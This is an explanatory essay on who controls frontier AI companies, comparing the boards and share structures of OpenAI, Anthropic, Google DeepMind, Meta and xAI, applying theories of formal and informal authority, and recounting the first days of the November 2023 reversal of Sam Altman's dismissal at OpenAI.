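# Informal authority in AI companies: how employees, shareholders and suppliers shape what boards can do

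## Who formally controls an AI company, and who else can influence it?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are corporations, and each has a charter, a set of founding documents that specifies who may make which decisions. The charter consists of the certificate of incorporation, the bylaws, any trust agreement and the stated mission. Most corporate charters give the final decision to whoever holds the most votes. However, the founders of OpenAI placed a nonprofit board above the investors, and the founders of Anthropic did the same with an independent trust, because they thought people with no money at stake would find it easier to put safety ahead of profit.

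A charter confers formal authority, the legal right to make a decision. Informal authority is power over decisions that comes instead from acceptance, information, promises, or dependence on what somebody supplies. Formal authority alone did not determine the outcome when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the right to dismiss him, but it took him back within days after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Harvard Law*.

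### What a board may do, and for whom

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law puts the business of a corporation under the direction of its board. The directors hire and fire the chief executive and approve strategy, budgets, large contracts and the issue of new shares. They also propose mergers and amendments to the certificate of incorporation, on which shareholders then normally vote. Executives run the company from day to day, and directors get most of their information about it from them.

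Directors owe a duty of care, which means informing themselves before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the interests of the corporation and its shareholders ahead of their own. Courts seldom second-guess a decision that informed and disinterested directors made in good faith, so these duties leave boards a wide range of choices. Within that range, an ordinary board answers to its shareholders, who can replace the directors if they dislike the results, or sell their shares to a buyer who will.

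A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and where the bylaws let them fill vacancies themselves, as at OpenAI's nonprofit, no one outside the board can vote them out. Lawyers call such a board self-perpetuating. The state attorney general, who supervises charities, can take its directors to court for misusing charitable assets, but not merely for poor judgement. This insulation protects a board whether it is resisting investors for good reasons or has simply gone wrong. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks protecting a bad board is the greater danger. His example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to install self-perpetuating directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. "Basically these people could do whatever they wanted," he told Gioino, however much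 damage they did to Unilever.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh more than profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit, which is the responsible development of advanced AI. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors had to choose between resisting Musk and a duty to accept his high price. If Twitter had been a PBC, Gadinis says, the law could have required them to consider other things as well. His remarks appear in HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*,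 a machine-assisted rewrite of a Canadian television report.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form constrains directors only weakly, though. It permits them to forgo profit but does not specify how much. Under the Delaware statute, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance profit against public benefit, so members of the public cannot sue even though the company's declared purpose is to benefit them. A PBC whose ordinary shareholders elect the whole board may therefore behave much like any other company.

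Anthropic changed who elects its directors. The company explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the "requisite accountability and incentives" to balance money against mission. It created a class of stock that carries the right to elect directors but has no claim on profits, and gave it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, but the LTBT is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve an aim, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). At first the trust could elect one of five directors, and the number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. The trustees also gained a right to advance notice of certain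 major board actions.

### Who holds formal control in late 2026

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. *Our structure*, published by OpenAI, states that the Foundation appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. Taylor (2025), as chair of the board, announced the restructuring that created this arrangement in *Built to benefit everyone*. Gioino writes that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also veto safety decisions. Almost the same people sit on both boards, which makes it hard to see the Foundation as an outside check on the company. The two directors the Foundation added by July 2026, the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY, joined both boards. By September the Foundation had also announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who votes on its board but only observes on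 the company's. Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board, but that may be too strong, because Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, was still a member in mid-2026.

Anthropic, which listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, divides control between its Long-Term Benefit Trust and its founders. The trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the remaining board seats, through a company in which each has one vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that it would have to act through the directors it elects. The trust's board majority may also be insecure. HeadTopics describes a seven-member board on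 which the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three, while the seventh needs both the trust's nomination and the consent of the board's nominating committee. Observers expect the founders to control that committee, and Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on it, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. If these accounts are right, the trust and the founders could each block the appointment of the seventh director.

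Google DeepMind has no board independent of its parent. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and runs it as a unit, and Google itself belongs to Alphabet, a listed company. Neither of Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, is its chief executive, but they own shares that carry ten votes each. As of 2025, these shares gave them a majority of all votes, enough to elect the whole Alphabet board.

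Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, controls the company through dual-class shares. Meta's directors can legally dismiss him, but he can then replace them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, identifies this arrangement as one of the models for Anthropic's share classes.

xAI belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, the company states that Musk elects a majority of the board for as long as he holds most of the votes in one class of shares, Class B. RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* adds that he would be chief executive and chair a board of nine. Only Class B holders can remove him from those posts. The overseers of several investment funds protested in a letter that he would have to vote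 against himself to lose his job, as Fortune (2026) reported.

| Company | Who elects most of the directors | That party's share of the equity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% in October 2025, on OpenAI's figures |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through Alphabet | A minority |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | A minority |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | 42%, as Fortune reported |

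In all five cases, most of the money at risk belongs to people who do not choose the board. The cases differ in how separate control is from management. At both Meta and SpaceX, the man who runs the company also elects the directors, so a board that tried to overrule him would not last. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the charter puts a separate body over the executives, and the two could realistically clash.

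### Who can withhold what

A non-board stakeholder is a person or firm with an interest in the company but no seat on its board. These stakeholders cannot make the board's decisions, but each has something the company needs.

- Employees can withhold their work, and in large enough numbers they can take it to a rival.
- Shareholders can withhold new money and, where law or charter gives them a vote, their consent to a merger or an amendment.
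- Suppliers of computing power can withhold the chips and data centres that a company needs to train and run its models.
- Large customers can withhold revenue, a stronger lever at OpenAI now that corporate clients provide most of its sales, as its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*.
- Donors can withhold gifts, which mattered most in OpenAI's early years, before its ambitions outgrew the $1 billion that backers had committed, a history that Hetzner (2023) gives in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*.
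- State attorneys general can withhold their agreement when a nonprofit reorganises its assets, and can go to court to stop it.

The same party often appears on this list several times. Current and former employees hold shares in OpenAI alongside outside investors, and Microsoft, which owned roughly 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, has also supplied it with computing power. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which sells Anthropic computing equipment and offers to finance some of the payments, also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November 2026. Google bought about $10 billion of stock in the same round of sales. That purchase reduced the further financing Anthropic could request from Google, subject to conditions, from $20 billion to $10 billion.

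Shareholders' voting rights can be a poor guide to their influence. Anthropic states that its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of stock that generally has no votes. If those partners have influence, it comes from the equipment and credit they provide.

### Three ways past a charter

The mildest way to get around a charter is to influence how the board uses its rights. The board may be persuaded by an argument, or it may foresee the consequences of refusing. Fried expects investors to have this kind of influence at Anthropic. When he spoke to Gioino in June 2026, before the listing, a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, and he predicted that the trustees would "back off" from any plan that investors strongly disliked. The power to overrule the trust seems to have shifted since then to the founders and employees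 together, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the October prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Fried's prediction is hard to test because outsiders can't distinguish a board that gives way in advance from one that agrees. He concedes that nobody has yet put Anthropic's arrangement under pressure.

Opponents can also thwart a decision after the board has made it. OpenAI's employees did this in 2023, with help from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who offered a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Unilever did it to the directors of Ben & Jerry's, who announced in 2021 that they would not renew the licence of the brand's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and state divestments followed, and Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion of its market value over the next months. In 2022 Unilever granted the licensee a permanent right to sell in Israel and the territories it controls,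 which the directors had tried to prevent.

Fried and his co-author, Idan Reiter, conclude that guardians of this sort can hurt investors and defeat their own mission at the same time. They may be right about both companies, but by their count only three have tried the arrangement, and the third is Anthropic. The same two episodes could also mean that the guardians judged correctly but lost because their charters gave them no way to enforce a decision.

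The slowest way is to change the document. This usually requires the board's consent, and often that of shareholders or officials too; OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before its 2025 restructuring. A successful amendment lasts because it binds later boards, though it can be changed again through the same process. Fried told Gioino that if investors object to OpenAI's structure when it tries to list its shares, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. Unilever's last move is harder to classify. It spun off its ice cream businesses, including Ben & Jerry's, so the directors kept their charter but could no longer use it against Unilever.

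## Why does the right to decide not settle who decides?

The German sociologist Max Weber measured authority by how likely people are to obey a command. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he distinguished three grounds for regarding a command as legitimate. People may obey a traditional ruler because people have always obeyed such rulers. They may obey a charismatic leader because they believe the leader is exceptional. Or they may obey an official because they accept the rules that put the official in office, in which case they will obey the next holder of the office just as readily.

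A company's charter gives its board only legal authority, one of the three types Max Weber described. The board can remove a founder from office, but employees who followed him because they admired him may still admire him. Weber's types do not establish who wins when a lawful board and an admired founder want opposite things.

### Authority from below

Chester Barnard, who ran the telephone company New Jersey Bell for two decades, claimed in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. People accept an order only if they understand it, can carry it out, and believe that it fits the organisation's purpose and is compatible with their own interests as a whole. *Authority Revisited*, an article in a journal for training managers, concludes from this that nobody has exercised true authority until the subordinate is willing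 to obey.

Barnard argued that an order has authority only if the person receiving it accepts it. Most employees don't examine each instruction they get, which he explained by the "zone of indifference", the range of orders a person will follow without asking whether those orders have authority. The zone is wide if the rewards of belonging to the organisation far exceed the burdens, while someone who barely has a reason to stay will accept very few orders.

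Suppose an engineer values her job at 100 and her best alternative, or outside option, at 80. She will follow an order that makes the job worth up to 20 less to her, whether through effort, conscience or lost pay. If a rival then offers her work that she values at 95, her margin shrinks to 5, and she will quit over an order that makes the job worth 10 less, although she would have followed it the week before. Her board's legal powers have not changed. Microsoft's offer in November 2023 to hire anyone who left OpenAI reduced employees' margins in this way, though it is harder to say whether a whole workforce can act on such an offer together than whether one engineer can.

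Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist, adopted the idea in the 1940s and called the range the zone of acceptance. In a 1951 paper he made it part of his definition of authority. Under that definition, a boss has authority over workers who let the boss choose their actions, and they will allow this only if the choice stays within a certain set. Rantakari's *Simon Says?* compares organisations whose members gather and share information and then plan together with organisations in which a superior processes all the information and the rest follow instructions without evaluating them again. Members have good reason to accept the second arrangement because it saves them the work of evaluation, but it does so only while they are willing to follow instructions without evaluating them.

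According to Dubnick and Justice (2014), Barnard concluded nearly two decades later that he had overemphasised executive authority, and that moral responsibility might be a stronger guide to people's conduct in organisations. Their paper, *Barnard's Regret*, proposes replacing self-interested indifference with ethical acceptance, a willingness to act for the institution because one thinks it right. This change matters for a company that recruits people by its mission. Its staff may tolerate a lot for that mission, but they may also refuse an order, even when they are well paid to follow it, because they think the board has misread the mission.

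Bosses have the last word in most disputes, which is an obvious objection to Barnard. *The Concept of Authority* tries to reconcile this with Barnard's view using Simon's zone. Inside the zone, the superior decides and the subordinate complies, but at its edge the subordinate decides whether to keep complying. *Incorporating the contrary* criticises Barnard for a different reason, arguing that the way he divides up his concepts is an attempt to legitimate the dominance of formal organisations.

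The theory's main weakness, which neither criticism addresses, seems to be that it can become true by definition, because an order counts as inside the zone if people obey it and outside if they don't. To predict whether people will obey, one has to estimate beforehand what they get from staying, what they could get elsewhere and how much they would lose by obeying.

### Control without disobedience

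Barnard's subordinates get their way by refusing, but *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) showed how a subordinate can get his way without refusing anything. The paper distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over it. In its model, an agent works under a principal who has formal authority. The paper's first example of such a pair is a board of directors and its management.

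Several projects are possible, and at first they all look alike. At least one would do serious harm, so nobody wants to pick at random. The board learns what every project is worth with probability E, and management does so with probability e. Each side chooses how much time and effort to put into finding out. The board's favourite project would bring it a profit of B. Management's favourite would bring management a private benefit of b, such as better career prospects or easier work.

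The board and management may favour different projects. If management's favourite goes ahead, the board still gets αB on average, and if the board's favourite goes ahead, management gets βb on average. The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure how far their interests agree.

An informed board picks its own favourite. An uninformed board approves whatever an informed management proposes, because αB is better than nothing and choosing for itself would risk the harmful project. If neither side is informed, nothing happens. Management therefore holds real authority with probability (1 − E)e. Writing C(E) and c(e) for the costs of learning, the payoffs are:

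Board: EB + (1 − E)eαB − C(E)

Management: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − c(e)

With E = 0.2 and e = 0.8, management decides 64% of the time, although the board could overrule it at any moment.

| Who is informed | Probability | Who decides | Board gets | Management gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board, whether or not management is | 20% | Board | B | βb |
| Management only | 64% | Management | αB | b |
| Neither | 16% | No project | 0 | 0 |

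Suppose B and b are both 100, and α and β are both 0.5. Before costs, the board expects 20 from the decisions it makes itself and 32 from those management makes for it.

The board gets B if it becomes informed and eαB on average if it doesn't, where e is the probability that management is informed and α is the probability that management's preferred choice also suits the board. The board should therefore keep studying until the marginal cost equals (1 − αe)B. Management's marginal benefit from studying is (1 − E)b, where E is the probability that the board becomes informed and b is management's gain from getting its preferred choice. This benefit falls as E rises, because an informed board will reject management's proposal and the work will be wasted. Executives therefore show less initiative when the board is better informed.

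The board can even be worse off for being well informed. Suppose that the effort of learning reduces the board's payoff by 150E² and management's by 50e². This produces the probabilities above, E = 0.2 and e = 0.8, and leaves the board with a payoff of 46. If the board's reduction doubles to 300E², the board studies less and management works harder, so the probabilities become 0.09 and 0.91. Management's real authority rises from 64% to 83%, yet the board's payoff also rises, to about 48.

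That result depends on α. If α is 0.2, the same doubling lowers the board's payoff from 26.5 to 22.9. So rubber-stamping can be sensible for a board whose executives have roughly the same goals as it does, but it is a poor policy for a nonprofit board or independent trust that exists in case the executives' goals change.

### The part-time board

Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions, including overload, that shift real authority towards the subordinate even though the superior keeps every formal right. In their model of overload, a superior has many subordinates, and paying attention to one makes it harder to pay attention to the others. They conclude that a well-run firm is always overloaded, meaning that its last recruit costs more to supervise than he would bring in if everyone's effort stayed the same. The firm hires him anyway because a boss with too much to do can't stifle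 initiative. They add that she might do better still by promising to spend less time supervising, but nobody would believe her.

Directors with other jobs also struggle to find time to study proposals, even if they oversee only one company. The two bank chiefs on the OpenAI Foundation's board may be excellent judges of a proposal once they have studied it, but the model concerns how often they will find the time to do so.

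Urgency makes the problem worse. Suppose the board can investigate only after management has made its proposal, and the project will lose its value in T weeks. The board loses αB for each week of delay. Each week it also has a probability h of learning the truth, which would gain it an extra (1 − α)B in each remaining week. Ignoring interest, the board should wait only while h(1 − α)T is greater than α. If α is 0.5 and the chance of learning the truth is one in ten each week, the board should investigate a project with thirty weeks left but approve one with five weeks left without investigating.

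Aghion and Tirole note that directors who ignore the annual report until the documents arrive usually have to approve it. An executive whose project the board would dislike has a motive to propose it late, although the delay may arouse suspicion. The Anthropic trustees' right to advance notice of certain board actions is a partial remedy because it gives them more time to examine those actions.

Having several superiors has a less clear effect. Suppose five partners share the profit equally, and each faces the reading costs given above. Each gets only a fifth of the gain from being informed, and a colleague may have done the reading already. If all five make the same effort, the chance that at least one is informed is about 16%, compared with 20% for a single owner. But people who care about a mission don't split its value as they would a profit. If each of the five values a good decision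 at the full 100, that chance rises to about 53% with the same costs.

This favourable result assumes that the five agree on what they want. When superiors have different aims, Aghion and Tirole think one of them is more likely to stop the agent if each has a veto, but the agent may be able to play them off against each other if they decide collegially.

A part-time board also depends on executives for much of its information, and in the model they have a reason to withhold it. Each unit increase in E, the board's chance of being informed, changes management's payoff by (β − e)b. With the figures used so far, a ten-percentage-point increase lowers that payoff by 3. Executives gain from telling the board more only if β is greater than e. This happens when they expect an informed board to treat them well or when they know little themselves, so the candid executives will tend to be those who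 already trust their directors.

Aghion and Tirole find that paying an agent based on profit increases his real authority, because he works harder on his proposals and his superior has less reason to check them. This does little harm if the superior wants profit. They cite an account of General Electric in the 1980s, when headquarters managed its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and focused its own attention on aircraft engines and medical equipment, where performance was harder to measure. Nobody has a reliable measure of whether an AI company is developing AI responsibly, so a board with that task has to rely on its own attention rather than incentives, and a part-time board has little attention to give.

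### Authority on loan

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can give her agent formal authority, and she may want to, because an agent she can't overrule has more reason to gather information. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can't give away formal authority inside a firm, because she can always overturn a subordinate's decision. She may promise not to, but no court will enforce the promise, so he has authority only as long as she lets him keep it. To transfer it permanently, she would have to sell him the business.

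Yet bosses do let subordinates decide, sometimes for years, even when they dislike the decision. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy explain this with a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces but both parties keep because they value the relationship more than what they would gain by breaking it.

Suppose a boss has promised to approve whatever projects her subordinate finds. He searches hard because he knows his work will not be wasted. One day he brings her a project that suits him but will cost her L. She can veto it and save L, but he will then stop believing the promise and search less. As a result, she will lose D each year, the amount by which delegation improves her annual results after subtracting the losses from bad projects she would have to approve.

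If her discount rate is r, a payment a year from now is worth 1/(1 + r) of the same payment today. The yearly gains from keeping the promise are therefore worth

D/(1 + r) + D/(1 + r)² + D/(1 + r)³ + … = D/r

and she should keep it if L ≤ D/r, or equivalently if r ≤ D/L.

A boss who would lose 10 now from a project and gain 3 every year after will approve it if her discount rate is at most 30%. At 20% the future gains are worth 15 today, so she approves the project, but at 40% they are worth 7.5 and she vetoes it.

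The condition has to hold for the worst project that may come along, not just the average one. A boss who has accepted losses of 2 and 5 has given no evidence of whether she will accept a loss of 20. A subordinate's authority can therefore look secure for years, and he can still lose it the first time he uses it on something large.

Whether a boss keeps her promises also depends on how long people expect the relationship to last. For a patient boss with a discount rate of 10%, gains of 3 a year are worth 30. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that the relationship will end, the same gains are worth only 8, and she will break a promise that costs her 10 to keep. An impending sale or change of leadership could have this effect even if no one has become less honest.

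Baker, Gibbons and Murphy add that the boss's temptation to break her promise depends on what she knows. If she can see that a project will cost her 10, she wants to veto it. If she can't tell bad projects from good ones, and they are profitable on average, she has no reason to veto any of them. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, she rubber-stamps projects because she can't judge them, but here her ignorance also helps her keep her promise.

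A board may find it easier to keep a more modest promise, such as leaving every decision to management except those about safety. Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar arrangement, in which a superior who deals with many subordinates over time gains a reputation for overruling them only on important matters. But the board and the executives have to agree, at least roughly, on which decisions are about safety. If executives see the board's intervention as an ordinary power struggle presented as a safety matter, they will react as though the board had broken its promise.

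In an AI company, one first has to identify the boss. Mark Zuckerberg can replace Meta's directors, so in practice they decide only as long as he lets them. Anthropic's trust has firmer authority than a boss's promise would give it, because courts will enforce its rights until somebody changes them. But if the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the inequality applies to them. They will tolerate an unwelcome decision if they expect to lose less from it than they gain from keeping the trust independent, perhaps through the confidence of customers or recruits. Nobody outside the company can quantify that loss or gain.

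### Consent against loans

These accounts conflict. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy treat informal authority as something that a boss with formal authority lends to her subordinates and can take back, while Barnard holds that she has no authority to lend until they consent to it.

Barnard explains the OpenAI reversal of 2023 better than the loan model does. The model accounts for the board letting Sam Altman run the company and then withdrawing that permission, but not for the board taking him back. A boss in the model knows what she will lose by breaking a promise and breaks it only if she gains more than she loses, so she has no reason to change her mind a few days later. One could reasonably repair the model by supposing that the directors had misjudged how much cooperation they would lose, but then the outcome depends on whether the staff would accept the decision, as Barnard argued.

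The loan model also cannot easily explain why Altman still had influence after he lost his job, since the board was no longer lending him any authority. Barnard's account can, because it distinguishes the authority of position, which people attribute to whoever holds a post, from the authority of leadership, which they grant to a person for ability. Someone with both can get people to accept orders far outside their usual zone. A board can give or take away the authority of position, but not the authority of leadership. In Weber's terms, the dispute set the board's legal authority against Altman's charismatic authority.

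Aghion and Tirole's main model doesn't fit the reversal at OpenAI either. In the model, the principal loses control when she is uninformed, but OpenAI's directors had already decided and acted. The model doesn't need to let the agent quit, because the principal's decisions never leave him worse off than he would be with no project. Quitting enters only in a variant that Aghion and Tirole mention but don't work out, in which the principal's choice seriously hurts the agent.

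They do offer something closer to this case, which they call contingent delegation. The agent may act without prior approval, and the principal can stop him afterwards, but only at a loss to herself. She will therefore step in only if the damage exceeds that loss. Their examples include impeaching a president and removing a management team after a takeover. Dismissing a chief executive works the same way, and if the workforce may leave with him, the loss could be most of the company. The model takes the size of the loss as given, so estimating it means returning to what employees will accept.

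Barnard's theory that authority depends on consent from below does little to explain why a board whose staff would obey it still approves proposals it would reject if it understood them. The board's lack of information explains that. The theory also doesn't explain why a Meta director who defied Zuckerberg would lose the seat even if every engineer at the company sympathized. The loan model is enough to explain that case.

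His book also does not cover how executives deal with boards and stockholders, so applying it to a boardroom means extending it. The extension is particularly strained for outsiders. Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's and was not its subordinate when it granted the licence that the brand's directors opposed. A chip supplier has power over an AI developer because the developer needs its chips, whether or not anyone has given an order.

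The theories roughly fit together if we distinguish between the inside of Simon's zone and its edge. As long as nobody is thinking of leaving, the two economic models apply, and who decides depends on what the board knows and what it has promised. Once an order falls outside the zone, the result depends on how well each side could manage without the other, and we can predict little from the board's legal right. But a board may not find out where the edge lies until it has crossed it. Barnard thought part of an executive's skill was not making decisions that cannot be made effective, but a board that follows this advice too cautiously will never use its powers, and outsiders will be unable to tell whether it still has them.

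Aghion and Tirole admit that real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often a board overrules its executives can mislead, because executives who expect a refusal won't make the proposal, so a powerful board and a powerless one may both have a count of zero. They suggest asking people in the organisation, or checking afterwards whose interests the decisions served. They also suggest finding out whom people try to win over, since few will try hard to persuade a director whose vote makes no difference.

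## How was OpenAI's November 2023 board decision reversed in five days?

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, executives, investors and Microsoft spent the weekend trying to change the minds of four directors. These efforts suggest that the four still had power, though by then it was mostly the power to refuse. No outsider had a vote that could force them to resign or reinstate Altman, but the directors couldn't make the company work without him.

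Reporters at the time relied heavily on anonymous sources, but several participants have since testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. After a three-week trial in Oakland in spring 2026, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict doesn't settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, because the lawsuit was not about his dismissal.

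### Four votes out of six

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members that autumn. Altman, Brockman (the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked for the company. The other three were outsiders with no equity in it: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman. If any one of them had sided with Altman and Brockman, the board would have split three to three.

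Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition, he testified that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after a series of directors left. When he talked to the three outside directors, they asked him for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to those three because he thought that if Altman heard about the discussions, he would find a way to end them.

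The memo was long but weakly supported. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people they concerned. He conceded in the deposition that he had believed he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, but had not really known. He also said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters.

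The outside directors had grievances of their own. Toner described hers in a May 2024 interview, which appears in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that when she co-wrote a paper that seemed to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever testified that he too had supported removing her at one point. In October 2023, two executives told the directors that they could not trust Altman and sent documents to support this.

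Witnesses have since supported much of this under oath. Toner testified that the board acted on a "pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than on a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman, also under oath, disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest. However, the four witnesses against him were not independent of one another, because Sutskever had relied on Murati and the outside directors had read Sutskever's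 memo.

### Friday 17 November

According to an account Brockman posted that night, Sutskever told Altman in a video meeting at noon that the board was dismissing him, and soon afterwards told Brockman in a separate call that he was off the board (O'Brien, 2023). In their announcement, the directors said they were dismissing Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but they gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). They made Murati interim chief executive and said that Brockman would stay at the company and report to the chief executive.

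The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. Hetzner records that the investor Vinod Khosla asked on X whether the meeting had been legal and whether the directors had given proper notice. But WilmerHale, the law firm that the next board hired to investigate, found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified at the trial that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but on this point he agreed with OpenAI's own investigators.

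The directors could not control what other people did next. Brockman quit within hours (Giles, 2023, *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*). Three more people, including research director Jakub Pachocki, left the same night, according to a report by The Information cited in SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, at first accepted the change and said it remained "committed to Mira and their team".

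McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Her testimony is good evidence that the board heard these reports, but weaker evidence that the calls took place. Either way, Altman and Brockman were free to talk to anyone, and the directors had little to counter whatever they were telling people.

The decision was reversed partly because the directors had prepared it in secret. Toner said they told almost nobody except their lawyers before the vote, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. The secrecy made the vote possible, but it also meant that employees, investors and Microsoft learned the board's conclusion without seeing any of the evidence for it. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected the staff "to feel strongly either way", which in Chester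 Barnard's terms means he thought the order lay inside their zone of indifference.

### The weekend

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and other investors spent Saturday and Sunday trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired, according to *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post. The investors included Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global. As investors in the for-profit company, they had no vote on the nonprofit's board.

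OpenAI's executives also met the directors. Sutskever testified that the executives argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. By his account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. He said she might be right in some extreme circumstances, but was not in these. Toner has since said that the directors did not want the company to fall apart, and that employees were wrongly told the only options were Altman's immediate return or the company's destruction. Her remark to the executives may have been about what the mission allowed in principle, but the employees who heard of it took it as a plan.

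Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, and that they held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended very quickly. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he confirmed the talks at the trial. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive of the merger than he was, and Toner as the most supportive. Toner publicly disputed this, saying that she had not made the call happen and that the others had not favoured a merger, as quoted by Marketing AI Institute.

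On Sunday night Murati told a director that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back, according to the Bloomberg report. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and two days earlier the board had called her "exceptionally qualified" to run OpenAI in his place. In a text exchange that became a trial exhibit, Altman asked her while he was out of office whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

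The board still had the right to appoint the chief executive, and it used that right again, passing over Murati to name Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch who had publicly taken the dangers of AI seriously. Shear promised to hire an independent investigator and reform the management team within 30 days. The Decoder's *OpenAI crumbles in just three days* (2023) reports that he also denied that Altman's dismissal had anything to do with a "specific dispute" over safety, and said he would not have taken the job unless the board supported selling OpenAI's models. Shear was willing to run the company without Altman, but he was an outsider and had no following there.

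Nadella announced within hours that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. For a moment the affair seemed to be over, wrote Shontell (2023) in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*. Microsoft also committed to hiring any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them. The directors could keep Altman out of OpenAI, but they could not stop Microsoft from hiring him and his former colleagues.

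### Monday 20 November

On Monday, employees signed a letter telling the board they were "unable to work for or with people that lack competence, judgment and care" for the mission and the staff. They said they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone, unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman. They also complained that the directors had never explained his dismissal and that the directors had said destroying the company could be consistent with its mission.

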